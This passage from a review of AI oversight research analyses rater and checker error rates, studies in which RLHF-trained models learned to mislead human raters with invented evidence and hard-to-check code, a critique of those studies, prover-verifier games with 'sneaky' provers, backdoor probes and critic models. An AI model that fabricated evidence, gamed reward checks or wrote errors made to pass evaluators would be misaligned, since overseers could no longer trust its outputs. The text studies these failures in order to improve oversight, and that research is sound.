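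Checking programs are also sensitive to format, but they mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In an audit cited by Gupta and Joshi, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference but written differently. A policy trained against such a checker can learn the expected format without becoming less accurate. On a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, a rule-based checker had a false negative rate of 10.4% and no false positives, while a language-model judge had a false negative rate of 16.2% and a false positive rate of 33.6%. The judge is more dangerous to train against because its false positives reward the policy for wrong answers.

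### The rater ceiling

Some tasks may be so hard that a rater cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones at all. Let $a$ be the chance that the rater approves a right output, $b$ the chance that they approve a wrong one, and $c$ the share of the policy's outputs that are right. The policy's average approval is

$$c\,a + (1-c)\,b = b + (a-b)\,c.$$

The policy is rewarded for being right only to the extent that $a$ exceeds $b$. If the rater cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones, $a-b$ is zero and approval does not depend on $c$. This point is called the *rater ceiling*.

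More ratings help only if raters approve right answers more often than wrong ones. If 60% of raters approve each right answer and 40% approve each wrong one, a single rater is mistaken 40% of the time, but a majority vote of 101 independent raters is mistaken 2% of the time. If 70% approve right answers and 70% approve wrong ones, a thousand ratings of either will show about 70% approval.

Adding judges helps less when their votes are correlated. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges were worth about two independent votes. By the usual formula, $m$ votes with correlation $\rho$ are worth $m/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent votes, so the correlation was about 0.44. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be worth at most about 2.3 independent votes.

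More optimization does not help either. In the earlier example with hard prompts, very heavy optimization made nearly all outputs right only because the rater slightly preferred right answers to convincing errors. If the rater approved both equally often, training would remove the plainly wrong outputs but leave right answers and convincing errors in their original ratio of one to two, so the policy would be right at most a third of the time.

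Few evaluators in these studies are exactly at the ceiling. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 17% of Qwen3-32B's wrong answers, so the gap between its approval rates for right and wrong answers could be as large as 17 points, compared with up to 68 points for Llama's answers. But this gap is an average over many kinds of wrong answer. Some kinds may be approved more often than right answers, and optimization favors those. Whether the most convincing errors are approved more often than right answers therefore matters more than the size of the average gap.

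### Whether easier checking or more expertise lifts the ceiling

Checking an answer is often much easier than producing it. Multiplying two primes, for instance, is far easier than factoring their product. The anagrams in the 2024 study are another example, since they were among the few tasks that non-experts could check reliably.

The reply works when a short test settles whether an answer is right, but many tasks have no such test. The judges in the 2025 study often checked an answer by solving the problem again, which is no easier than producing an answer. Being able to solve a problem also did not ensure accurate judging. On the easiest mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their accuracy as judges differed by about 10 points. Zhou, Xu and colleagues think that a judge may know the right method and still miss a subtle mistake in someone else's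 solution.

Another option is to use better raters. The programmers were extremely accurate on Python programs, but the clinician's score shows that relevant training doesn't guarantee high accuracy. Among the language-model judges, accuracy rose almost linearly with the number of problems they could solve when the problems were of medium difficulty, but hardly rose when they were hard. In one range of hard mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both had an accuracy of around 0.7 as judges.

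That plateau doesn't show how a judge that reliably solved the hard problems would perform, because even the best judges failed on many of them. Zhou, Xu and colleagues suggest that judges need to pass a fairly high threshold of problem-solving ability before their checking improves. Experts who are already past that threshold might do much better.

Raters are also more accurate when they have more time. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) tested people on questions about long passages under a time limit. Without help, they scored lower than the best model, which got 66%. With a model's help they reached 86%, still below the best human teams working without a time limit. The study tested answering rather than checking, but raters can't check an answer if they don't have time to find the paragraph it depends on. Wen and colleagues' ten-minute limit for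 judging a program may have limited how accurate their raters could be in the same way.

Expert raters and extra time therefore make it possible to judge harder tasks accurately, but each rating costs more, and a policy that keeps improving will produce errors that even these raters find harder to catch. Slow expert judgments may be more useful for auditing a sample of outputs than for supplying the whole training signal.

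### What fixed sets leave out

Gupta and Joshi point out that most published error rates for automated checkers come from fixed sets of outputs, while a checker used in training faces outputs that keep changing. They think fixed sets may understate how often a policy causes checker errors that it can exploit. The flaws in a fixed set may also differ from those that training produces. Recchia and colleagues took some flaws from models' real mistakes and had models or experts write others, and they warn that models trained to deceive or to win debates might make different ones.

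The 2025 study balanced right and wrong answers to estimate both error rates. To know how many approved outputs are wrong, a developer also needs to know how often the policy is right, which changes with training.

A small audit cannot rule out rare errors that optimization could make common. Suppose an audit of 200 base-policy outputs finds no wrong answers that the rater approved. At 95% confidence, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 1.5%. If they are spread evenly over prompts, best-of-64 could raise the rate to as much as 62%.

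Fixed sets can also make a rater look worse than they would be in training. Adversarially chosen questions, like those put to the clinician, include more convincing errors than an ordinary policy produces, and a policy that becomes right more often gives the rater fewer wrong answers to approve. To predict which effect will be larger, a developer needs to know how the rater judges the different answers a policy could give to the same question.

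## Human evaluators before and after preference training

To measure how training a policy on raters' approval affects their accuracy, researchers need people to judge the policy before and after training, because error rates on a fixed set of outputs don't capture the change. Wen and colleagues made this comparison with three training setups, and other researchers often cite the result as a natural example of a model learning to mislead people. Another team later reran one of the setups and concluded that faults in the training code probably explain much of the effect.

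Wen and colleagues use the term *unintended sophistry* for a policy getting better at convincing people that it is right without getting better at being right, when no developer intended this. In earlier experiments, researchers deliberately induced misleading outputs, for example by prompting a model to deceive people or by fine-tuning it on malicious examples. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary training also produces such outputs, so it matters a great deal how ordinary their training was.

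### Tasks, rewards and raters

One task uses QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues kept two of the four answers to each question, the right one and the wrong one with the most votes. The policy picks one and writes an argument for it. The gold label comes from three to five people who answered without a time limit. The other task is the programming one described earlier, which uses the APPS dataset.

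Both base policies had 7 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 531 examples of answers with arguments for the question task, and DeepSeek-Coder on 2,148 problems with correct solutions for the programming task. They then trained each policy with PPO. The question task had two alternative reward models. They trained the *task-specific* model on 8,525 human verdicts on answers with arguments, some written by people and some by GPT-4. They trained the *general* model on 38,716 comparisons in which visitors to Chatbot Arena judged responses to their own prompts. In the programming task, they rewarded the policy for programs that passed the two simplest tests, meaning the two that the most programs from the base policy passed.

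The raters who judged answers to the questions came from the freelancing site Upwork. All were native English speakers, and most were teachers, writers, editors or students. Wen and colleagues hired 45, gave each a trial round of ten arguments, and kept 35. They dropped people with very low accuracy, especially those who agreed with every argument. To judge the programs, they hired 20 students and kept 10 after a similar trial. Some of the rejected students had submitted verdicts that read like ChatGPT's, and others had tested programs with input in the wrong format.

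Raters had three minutes for each answer, with the passage on screen, and ten minutes for each program. A 5,000-token passage is perhaps 3,800 words and takes about 15 minutes to read, so raters could search it but not read all of it.

A correct verdict on an answer paid $3 and a wrong one $1.50. Programs paid according to confidence:

| Verdict on a program | If correct | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
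| 100% confident | $9 | $1 |
| 75% confident | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

Under this scheme, a rater who thinks a program is equally likely to be right or wrong earns an average of $5 by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming 75% confidence and $2 by answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" verdicts, and they warn against reading the confidence figures as probabilities. Approving and rejecting pay the same, so the scheme gives raters no reason to favor approval.

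Raters judged the outputs of both policies on 250 questions in each setup. They did not know which policy had produced each output, and no rater saw the same question twice.

### Approval rose and accuracy did not

In all three setups, training raised approval while accuracy barely moved. Raters made more errors afterwards and accepted more of the wrong outputs.

| Setup | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Raters' false positive rate |
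|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

These figures also show which kind of error grew. Let $A$ be the approval rate, $E$ the error rate, $c$ the share of outputs that are right, and $w$ the share of all outputs that are wrong but approved. Approvals consist of $w$ plus the right outputs that raters approve. Errors consist of $w$ plus the right outputs that raters reject. Adding the two gives $A + E = c + 2w$, so

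$$w = \frac{A + E - c}{2}.$$

If $c$ stays the same, $w$ changes by half the sum of the changes in approval and error. For programs, that is $(14.3 + 14.4)/2$, or about 14.4 points, so the whole rise in error comes from wrong programs that raters approved. For questions with the general reward, $w$ rose by 8.4 points, a little more than the error rate did, so raters rejected slightly fewer right answers.

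With the task-specific reward, by contrast, $w$ rose by 10.8 points and the error rate by 15.6, so raters also rejected more right answers, by about 4.8 points. Their final error rate was 58.5% on a choice between two answers, which is worse than chance. More convincing arguments for wrong answers cannot explain the 4.8-point increase. Perhaps the arguments for right answers got worse, or raters became suspicious of a style that the policy now used for everything.

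Training can change the false positive rate just by changing which questions a policy gets wrong. Suppose the base policy gets 100 questions wrong. On 60 of them the mistake is obvious and raters approve 20% of the answers, and on the other 40 it is subtle and they approve 70%. The false positive rate is 40%. If training fixes the 60 obvious mistakes and leaves the other 40 answers unchanged, the rate rises to 70%, although no answer has become more convincing. Wen and colleagues avoided this by computing the rate only on questions that both policies got wrong, which in the example gives 70% before and after.

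To have enough such questions, they drew 200 of the 250 from cases where the two policies were both right or both wrong, in balanced numbers, and the other 50 from cases where only one was right. They then reweighted the verdicts so that the approval and error rates describe each policy's ordinary mix of outputs.

Each false positive rate is based on about 100 outputs per policy. If raters judged each output once, the margin of error on each increase is roughly 13 points. The increases of 18 to 24 points exceed that margin, but their exact size is uncertain. Raters approved 41.0% of the same base policy's wrong answers in one question setup and 46.7% in the other.

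Wen and colleagues checked whether a few gullible raters had produced the result. The error rate rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward, and 90% for programs. The average increase per rater was statistically significant in all three cases, though barely so for programs ($p = 0.049$), which ten raters evaluated.

Raters also put no less effort into evaluating the trained policy's outputs. They used the full three minutes on answers from both policies. They spent 558 seconds on the trained policy's programs, compared with 540 on programs from before training, and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. They worked close to the time limit in both tasks, so the study does not show how they would have done with an hour.

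After the model's preference training, evaluators also approved more wrong answers with 100% confidence when judging question answering. For wrong programs, approvals rose mainly at 75% confidence. Wen and colleagues suspect that the evaluators knew how hard the problems were and hesitated to call any program free of bugs.

### What the raters missed

Raters had to give a reason for each verdict, and Wen and colleagues used these reasons to work out why raters missed the trained policies' mistakes.

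On the question task, both policies made up evidence, but the base policy's was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. On a question about redirecting funds toward open-access journals, the trained policy argued for the wrong answer with an invented quotation full of economic statistics, and the rater wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

The trained policy was also better at picking real sentences that seemed to support a wrong answer. In one science-fiction story, creatures called Belphins are robots, but both policies chose the answer "an alien race". One rater noticed that the base policy's quotation didn't rule out robots. The trained policy quoted lines in which the Belphins come from beyond the stars, and the rater found that this "provides the evidence needed".

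Coherence also mattered. In one case the base policy began by defending answer A but ended up supporting B, and the rater caught the contradiction. The trained policy tended to argue for one answer throughout, and its causal fallacies were subtler.

When judging programs, the raters mostly relied on tests they wrote themselves, and the base policy's wrong programs typically failed the first one. In the examples that Wen and colleagues describe, the trained policy's wrong programs passed all three to five of a rater's tests, even though those tests were not used in training. On one problem, the trained policy's program passed every test the rater tried but only 26.8% of the official tests. The base policy's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but looked worse to the rater, because its mistake was easy to find in a short, clearly named function.

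The trained policy's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. Raters who couldn't follow the logic had to fall back on tests, which was where the policy did well. (Prover-verifier games are an attempt to train policies in the opposite direction, toward answers that are easy to check.)

Raters also often scanned programs for code that breaks on unusual input. One problem asked whether a cinema clerk could give change to everyone in a line. The base policy's program looked up the previous two customers without checking that there were two, and the rater noticed this at once. The trained policy's program contained no such line. It passed all five tests the rater wrote, and the rater approved it.

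Wen and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate how raters went wrong, so we can't infer from them how common each kind of mistake is. The measurements of helper functions and complexity are better evidence because they cover the incorrect programs as a group.

### Training on true correctness

To test whether the flawed rewards or reinforcement learning itself was responsible, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with true correctness as the reward. Raters judged outputs on 160 of the 250 questions. This time accuracy rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than with the flawed rewards.

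In the question task, the reward depended only on the choice of answer, so training did not reward better arguments. The policy's arguments were generally unconvincing, and many raters answered "unsure", which counted as a rejection. In the programming task, raters became more confident and better calibrated.

The covariance formula predicts this kind of difference. The base policy and the algorithm stayed the same, and only the reward changed, which changed the outputs that training made more common. A reward that depends only on correctness is no higher for a convincing error than for an obvious one.

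Wen and colleagues also tested whether developers could catch such errors with a *probe*, a small detector that reads a model's internal activations. Other researchers had built one to catch a "sleeper agent", a model they had fine-tuned to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. The probe separated that model's bad outputs from its good ones with a score of 99.3%, where 50% is chance. Wen and colleagues tried to improve it by training a small neural network on the activations and searching over settings, but it did little better than guessing on their own trained policy.

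The original probe may have failed because it learned the difference between a model that affirms that it is helpful and one that denies it. A policy that writes a wrong program in good style may have no such internal state. The failure suggests that detectors that work on deliberately planted deception may not work on errors that emerge without being planted.

### The stories that the policy could not read

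Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, used the original code to rerun the question task with the general reward model. As Wen and colleagues had reported, the training reward rose while accuracy slipped.

They also found that each of their trained policies gave one letter, either A or B, on about 98% of questions. Wen and colleagues had not known that the base policy they released already chose B 88.5% of the time. If the trained policies that the raters saw also gave one letter almost every time, the policies' accuracy of about 50% only reflected how often that letter was correct, and training could have changed little besides the arguments.

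Chandna and colleagues found in the code that the policy never received most of the story. The program cut each prompt to a few hundred tokens, about a tenth of an average passage, although Llama 2 accepts 4,096. They gave GPT-4o the full and shortened stories and asked whether the shortened one still settled the answer. It did not for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. GPT-4o answered 95% and 92% of the questions correctly from the full stories, so it was a reasonable judge. The test was strict, however, because the shortened story had to settle the answer unambiguously. A policy might still guess better than chance on some questions where it did not.

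The reward models had even less information. During reinforcement learning, both received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but not the story. The task-specific reward model had not seen the stories when it learned from human verdicts either. Neither model could check the quotations or the answers, so both could reward little except how plausible an argument sounded.

A table in the original paper's appendix lists the inputs for the question task as the question and answer options, with no passage, so Chandna and colleagues are not quite right that the paper mentions none of this. But the table also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, even though the policy saw the start of it, so readers could easily take the entry as shorthand. The paper doesn't mention that the passage was cut, and its main text presents the pipeline as standard.

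They then changed three things:

- The policy and the reward model both received the full story.
- Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters and room for 128,000 tokens, replaced Llama 2.
- New prompts told the policy to reason before answering instead of afterwards, and told the reward model to check evidence and trust only verified quotations.

With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original study it went from about 52% to about 50%. The training reward now rose along with accuracy.

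To separate the causes, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but went back to using truncated stories and withholding the story from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which is strong evidence that the missing text stopped the policy from learning to answer correctly.

But accuracy did not fall in that run either. Chandna and colleagues define reward hacking as rising training reward with falling accuracy, so by their definition the hacking had already disappeared while the stories were still cut. They take this as a sign that the original result is fragile, since either a newer model or modest prompt changes were enough to remove it. That is fair, but it doesn't fit their summary, which attributes the reward hacking entirely to the missing information. Their run shows that something else contributed to the original fall in accuracy.

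Their definition also leaves out the outcome that Wen and colleagues worried about most. In the human study, approval rose while accuracy hardly changed. A policy whose arguments became more persuasive while its accuracy stayed flat would mislead raters without counting as reward hacking. Only people reading the arguments could have determined whether this happened in the run with the cut stories.

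The rerun has other limits, most of which Chandna and colleagues state. It covers one of the three setups, and no person judged any output. They say they did not test the new model and the new prompts separately partly because a single run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days. They did not rerun the task-specific setup, but they expect it to have the same problem because its reward model was never given the stories.

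Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming policy either. They evaluated the released base policy, which got 35% of programs right, about as in the original study, and measured how much text the code cut off. About a third of the problem statements exceeded the limit of 384 tokens. Programs also had to fit into 384 tokens, which may have pushed the policy toward dense, hard-to-read code. A policy that sees only part of a problem may also add complications to cover what it might be missing. Even so, they say they would be "somewhat surprised" if the limits explained most of the effect in this task.

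They also don't dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they accept that this has happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback. They question whether, and how much, ordinary training on paid raters' judgments produces misleading behavior.

### The original authors' reply

Wen and colleagues replied to Chandna and colleagues in a section of the critique's LessWrong version, published in December 2025. They describe their study as a *model organism*, a system built with a known flaw so that researchers can study its effects. On this view, the design included the flaws in the reward but not the deception, since they did not prompt the policy to deceive anyone, fine-tune it on deceptive examples or reward deception directly. They argue that using a hackable reward doesn't automatically count as eliciting misbehavior on purpose, because by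 that standard using a reward model fitted to human preferences would count too.

The researchers defend the shortened stories as realistic because popular training software cuts long inputs. The largest laboratories may have enough computing power to avoid this, but many other companies may not. The researchers left the story out of the reward model's input because people with limited time can't check every answer against a long text. Earlier studies had also given judges less information than the model they were judging. The researchers add that intentionality "is a spectrum" and stand by their claim that the study illustrates unintended sophistry.

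The point about intention is reasonable, since nobody rewarded the policy for inventing statistics, and the training did not include the step from fooling a reward model to fooling people. The defense of realism is weaker. A developer who must shorten a story can keep far more than a tenth of it. Chandna and colleagues point out that the judges in the earlier studies had help that this reward model lacked, such as a tool that verified quotations and, in some conditions, an opponent arguing the other side. The task-specific reward model also learned from people whom the earlier researchers had told to do their best without a time limit, so it is an odd stand-in for a hurried reader.

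Another objection, in a reader's comment under the post, is that neither the commenter nor the papers citing the study had understood it as a model organism. Wen and colleagues had distinguished their work from an earlier experiment because that experiment used "brittle rewards designed to be hacked". The commenter concludes that the study supports only the weaker claim that a faulty RLHF setup can produce a misleading model. That fairly describes what the experiment tested on the question task, although the raters' errors were still real.

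### What holds up

Chandna and colleagues do not challenge the human measurements, in which people who had the full passage and money at stake approved more of the model's wrong outputs after preference training than before. It is still unclear which kinds of training have this effect.

The evidence for programs is fairly good. The policy learned to pass simple tests, the raters relied on simple tests, and the official tests caught errors that the simple ones missed. The control policy, which trained on the full set of tests, presumably worked under the same length limits, and raters judged its programs accurately, so the limits alone probably don't explain the raters' errors. But there were only ten raters, and the reward was a program that imitated their habits, not a model fitted to their ratings. The result therefore applies to policies trained against an evaluator with a known weakness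 that people share.

One interpretation that fits both studies' results on questions is that rater error grows when the policy can't answer correctly. Average approval, from the last section, is $b + (a-b)c$. The policy can raise $c$, its share of right outputs, by learning to answer correctly, or raise $b$, the approval rate for wrong outputs, by making its wrong answers more convincing.

Suppose raters approve 70% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones, and the policy is right half the time. With the cut stories, about 13% of the questions have a clear answer. A policy that gets all of those right and guesses on the rest is right about 56% of the time, which raises its approval rate by 1.5 percentage points. If it instead learns to make its wrong answers so convincing that raters approve 65% of them, its approval rate rises by 10 points. With the full story, a policy that learned to be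 right 95% of the time would gain about 11 points, so learning the truth would raise approval at least as much as learning to persuade. A reward model that never sees the story rewards correctness even less than these raters do, because it cannot check which answer is right.

The rerun cannot show whether the policy's missing text or the reward model's mattered more, because Chandna and colleagues restored or removed both together. Restoring the full story to one model at a time would separate the two effects. Another check would be to compare the increase in false positives between questions that could be answered from the shortened story and questions that couldn't. The existing human data are too sparse for this comparison, since only about a dozen of the roughly 100 shared wrong answers would be to answerable questions.

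If the reading is right, the result matters beyond this particular code, because a cut-off prompt is only one of many reasons a policy may be unable to solve a problem. In the earlier worked examples, too, the rater's error rose on the hard prompts and barely changed on the easy ones.

Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, gave a different explanation before the critique appeared. Xu proves that the best policy for a reward can change abruptly when two outputs have nearly equal rewards, because a tiny change in the reward can then reverse their ranking. A bonus for keeping outputs varied removes these jumps but lowers the reward somewhat. Xu treats the findings of Wen and colleagues as a case in which policies shift from truthful answers to persuasive ones. The mathematics may well apply to choices between similar arguments, but the base policy for the questions chose the right one of two answers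 only about 52% of the time, which is close to chance, so it had little truthfulness to lose.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only two tasks, did not compare raters of different ability, and asked raters only whether an output was right or wrong. Raters might be harder to fool if they gave more detailed feedback. The paper also warns that developers may miss the problem. They usually discover that a policy is gaming a metric by reading a few outputs, but this doesn't work when the outputs convince developers too.

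The most useful missing experiment is a human study of a policy trained with the full stories. In the corrected run, the share of wrong answers fell from 51% to 28%. If raters' false positive rate on those answers had still risen from 46.7% to 70.2%, as it did with the general reward in the original study, the share of all outputs that were wrong but approved would have fallen from about 24% to 20%. Raters would have approved fewer wrong answers overall, even though the remaining ones were harder to catch.

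## Training for correctness, training for checkability, and help for raters

When Wen and colleagues rewarded policies for true correctness, raters still judged the programs well but found many of the arguments on the question task unconvincing. So even a correct reward may produce outputs that people struggle to judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI measured this loss of clarity and then tried to prevent it through training. Other researchers have tried to help the raters, usually by giving them a model that points out mistakes.

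### Correct answers that people cannot follow

Kirchner and colleagues trained a large model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school math problems with known answers. The reward depended only on a program's check of the final answer. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each question in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right.

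Human contractors then judged solutions from before training and from two later stages. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that the contractors made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimized solutions. They also took longer, and their accuracy fell most on questions that the policy could not reliably solve.

The full study had 75 contractors and collected 15,983 judgments. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge a whole solution, without a calculator or scratch paper. OpenAI paid them for finishing the task, did not tell them which verdicts were right, and capped their work at four hours to limit practice and fatigue. The analysis left out four contractors who did no better than guessing.

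Each contractor saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so the result measures how well people could tell them apart, not how many mistakes they would make on the policy's usual mix. Suppose raters misjudge 15% of solutions before training and 30% afterwards, equally often for right and wrong ones, and the policy's accuracy rises from 40% to 80%. Wrong solutions that raters approve would then fall from 9% of all outputs to 6%, while right solutions that they reject would rise from 6% to 24%, so the main harm would be that raters reject good work.

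The time limit probably contributed. At 240 words a minute, a person reads 180 words in 45 seconds, and a policy that solves each problem several times can easily write more than that.

The ideal formula for training with a KL penalty does not predict this result, because it leaves the relative odds of two correct solutions unchanged. Shared weights may explain the difference, since a habit that helps on hard problems, such as trying several methods, can spread to easier ones. The KL penalty was small and did little to preserve the original style.

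Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, looked for a similar loss in 12 open models that reason at length before answering. They gave much smaller models the beginnings of this reasoning and recorded whether they could finish the problem. Across 84,396 pieces of reasoning, more accurate models tended to help the small ones less (correlation −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate but ranked 11th for helpfulness, while Kimi-K2-Thinking, also among the most accurate, ranked first. The comparison involved no human readers and covered only finished models, so it can't isolate the effect of training for correctness.

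### Prover-verifier games

Kirchner and colleagues' remedy is a *prover-verifier game*, which Cem Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. A strong model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much weaker model, the verifier, scores how convincing they are. The goal is a prover whose solutions the verifier can reliably check. Let $\mathrm{correct}(x,z)$ be 1 if solution $z$ gives the right answer to problem $x$ and 0 otherwise, and let $v(x,z)$ be the verifier's score, between 0 and 1. A prover $\pi$ is *checkable* if two conditions hold:

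- **Completeness:** for every problem, the prover's solution is right and the verifier accepts it, so $\mathrm{correct}(x,\pi(x)) = v(x,\pi(x)) = 1$.
- **Soundness:** for every problem and every prover $\pi'$ of the same model family, if $\mathrm{correct}(x,\pi'(x)) = 0$, then $v(x,\pi'(x)) = 0$.

Soundness is much stricter than a low false positive rate on one policy's outputs, because it covers every wrong solution that any model in the family could write. A sound verifier has no exploitable errors, however far training moves the policy. Kirchner and colleagues prove that, with unrestricted provers, both conditions hold exactly when the game has an equilibrium in which the verifier commits to its scoring first and the provers respond as well as they can. Real verifiers are imperfect, so the researchers aimed for high accuracy and a low false positive rate against a limited set of attacks.

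Training runs in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to score right solutions above wrong ones. Its examples come from the base prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. The prover trains with PPO in two roles, which its prompt assigns at random. The *helpful* role earns reward for right solutions that convince the verifier, and the *sneaky* role for wrong solutions that convince it.
3. The new solutions, including the sneaky ones, join the verifier's examples for the next round.

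Both models restart from their original weights each round, and they train on separate halves of the problems. If $V'$ is a solution's verifier score minus the average for its batch, the prover's reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role,} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not,} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0. \end{cases}$$

A sneaky prover therefore gets a reward of 0.8 for a wrong solution that scores 0.8 above average, −0.8 for a correct solution with the same score, and −1 for any unconvincing solution. An alternative reward, which gave a fixed penalty to every solution that did not fit the prover's role, worked worse. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles developed different styles under this reward, so the verifier could learn to recognize the sneaky style without learning to find errors.

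With the main reward, the verifier became harder to fool. New sneaky provers trained to attack it needed more steps to succeed in later rounds. A verifier with a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute resisted every attack after the initial round, at least for the 8,000 steps the attacks lasted. One with a thousandth remained vulnerable to some attacks until round 4. The method broke down when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, and also when it had as much as the prover.

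The sneaky solutions became subtler. Early ones rambled or contained several obvious mistakes. A later one, from round 3, answers a problem in which two roommates need to paint 1,150 square feet and a gallon covers 400. The solution is orderly throughout but gives 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it calculates that they need four gallons instead of three and overstates each roommate's share by $25. Contractors' accuracy on sneaky solutions also fell over the rounds, but this result comes from a flawed pilot with ten people, who judged the rounds in order over a month.

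### What checkability cost

The main human study covered the helpful prover. Contractors judged its solutions more accurately and quickly in later rounds, and by the end they did as well as on solutions from before training. Training the prover against the verifier therefore also helped people check its solutions, although the reward used no human judgments.

In exchange, the prover gained only about half as much accuracy as one trained purely for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts their accuracies at about 60% and 80%, respectively. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a *legibility tax*. They note that stopping the correctness training earlier would have produced a less accurate but more readable prover, but they knew of no principled way to choose when to stop.

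They also tried a version closer to ordinary RLHF, with no roles and the verifier's score as the only reward. The verifier became more robust over the rounds, but people's accuracy on the solutions did not change significantly. This result also comes from the flawed pilot, so it is only weak evidence that rewarding convincingness alone does not make solutions easier for people to judge.

The main method needs known answers during training. A developer who has those answers can grade the outputs without raters, so the benefit depends on whether clear writing carries over to problems without known answers. The study used one fairly easy dataset and did not test this.

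Kirchner and colleagues suggested using one model to solve problems and another to write up the solutions, and Kim and Lee built such a system. Kim and Lee train a *solver* only for right answers, then train a *translator* to rewrite its solutions so that a verifier can check them. The translator must keep the solver's answer, so completeness now requires only that the verifier accept the solutions whose answers are right. A *sneaky translator* learns to argue for wrong answers, and is given the true answer so that it can avoid arguing for that one.

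| System (Kim and Lee) | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Base model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so accuracy hardly fell. The gap between this method and the ordinary game may overstate the benefit of separating the two jobs, because the ordinary game achieved only 27% of the gain from correctness training here, compared with about half at OpenAI. Kim and Lee note that the model in their version of the ordinary game had no room to reason before writing its proof, which may be another main cause of the gap between the methods.

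It is unclear whether the translations help people, because nobody ran a human study. The solver got 43% of the test problems wrong, and the translator has to write up those solutions too. When the answer is wrong, the translator gets the most reward for a version that scores just above the group's average. Kim and Lee found that the translations became shorter and more structured, which could make a wrong solution easier to catch or more persuasive.

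### Critiques for raters

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, gave people written criticisms of answers without changing the answers. They trained language models to summarize a particular aspect of a passage and to criticize such summaries. People looking for flaws found about 50% more when they could see a model's critiques. The critiques also helped people find the intended flaw 50% more often in summaries that others had written to mislead.

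Saunders and colleagues found that larger models criticized their own answers better, even though those answers were harder to criticize. But they found no clear sign that the ability to explain a flaw was catching up with the ability to recognize a bad answer, so a model may detect a problem that it cannot explain to a rater.

OpenAI's CriticGPT, a GPT-4-based critic of computer code, followed in 2024 (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). To train it, the researchers had contractors insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each one. The contractors also checked that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. They then rated new critiques, and the researchers used RLHF to train the critic on those ratings.

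The critic is also a policy trained on human ratings, so it can learn to describe bugs that sound real but do not exist. Inserting known bugs gave raters something to check the critiques against. Without these bugs, raters agreed less often about which critique was better, and the resulting critics were worse.

In OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), CriticGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, who spent around 50 minutes on each example. On errors ChatGPT had made on its own, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. Longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique often deleted comments and rarely added any. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer.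 People with CriticGPT's help outperformed people without it 60% of the time.

In a later post about its code reviewer for Codex, OpenAI described CriticGPT as unsuitable for practical deployment. The newer reviewer can read the whole repository and run code, and developers can ask it for every possible finding or only the most certain ones. GPT-5.1-Codex found more real bugs than GPT-5 and raised fewer false alarms, but for any given model, catching more bugs still means raising more false alarms.

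AI reviewers' false alarms can be much more common in mathematics, where raters are likely to need help, than on general issues. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a panel checked the problems that AI reviewers flagged in scientific papers without planted errors. For most systems, under 10% of the flags were clearly false. But among the leading systems, 30% of the mathematical flags on astrophysics papers and 67% of those on machine-learning papers were false, compared with 3% of flags about general issues.

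A stricter prompt cut GPT-5.5's false flags on machine-learning papers from 12 to 9, but it also cut total flags from 131 to 69. The share of flags that were false therefore rose from 9% to 13%, which gave the rater less reason to trust each one.

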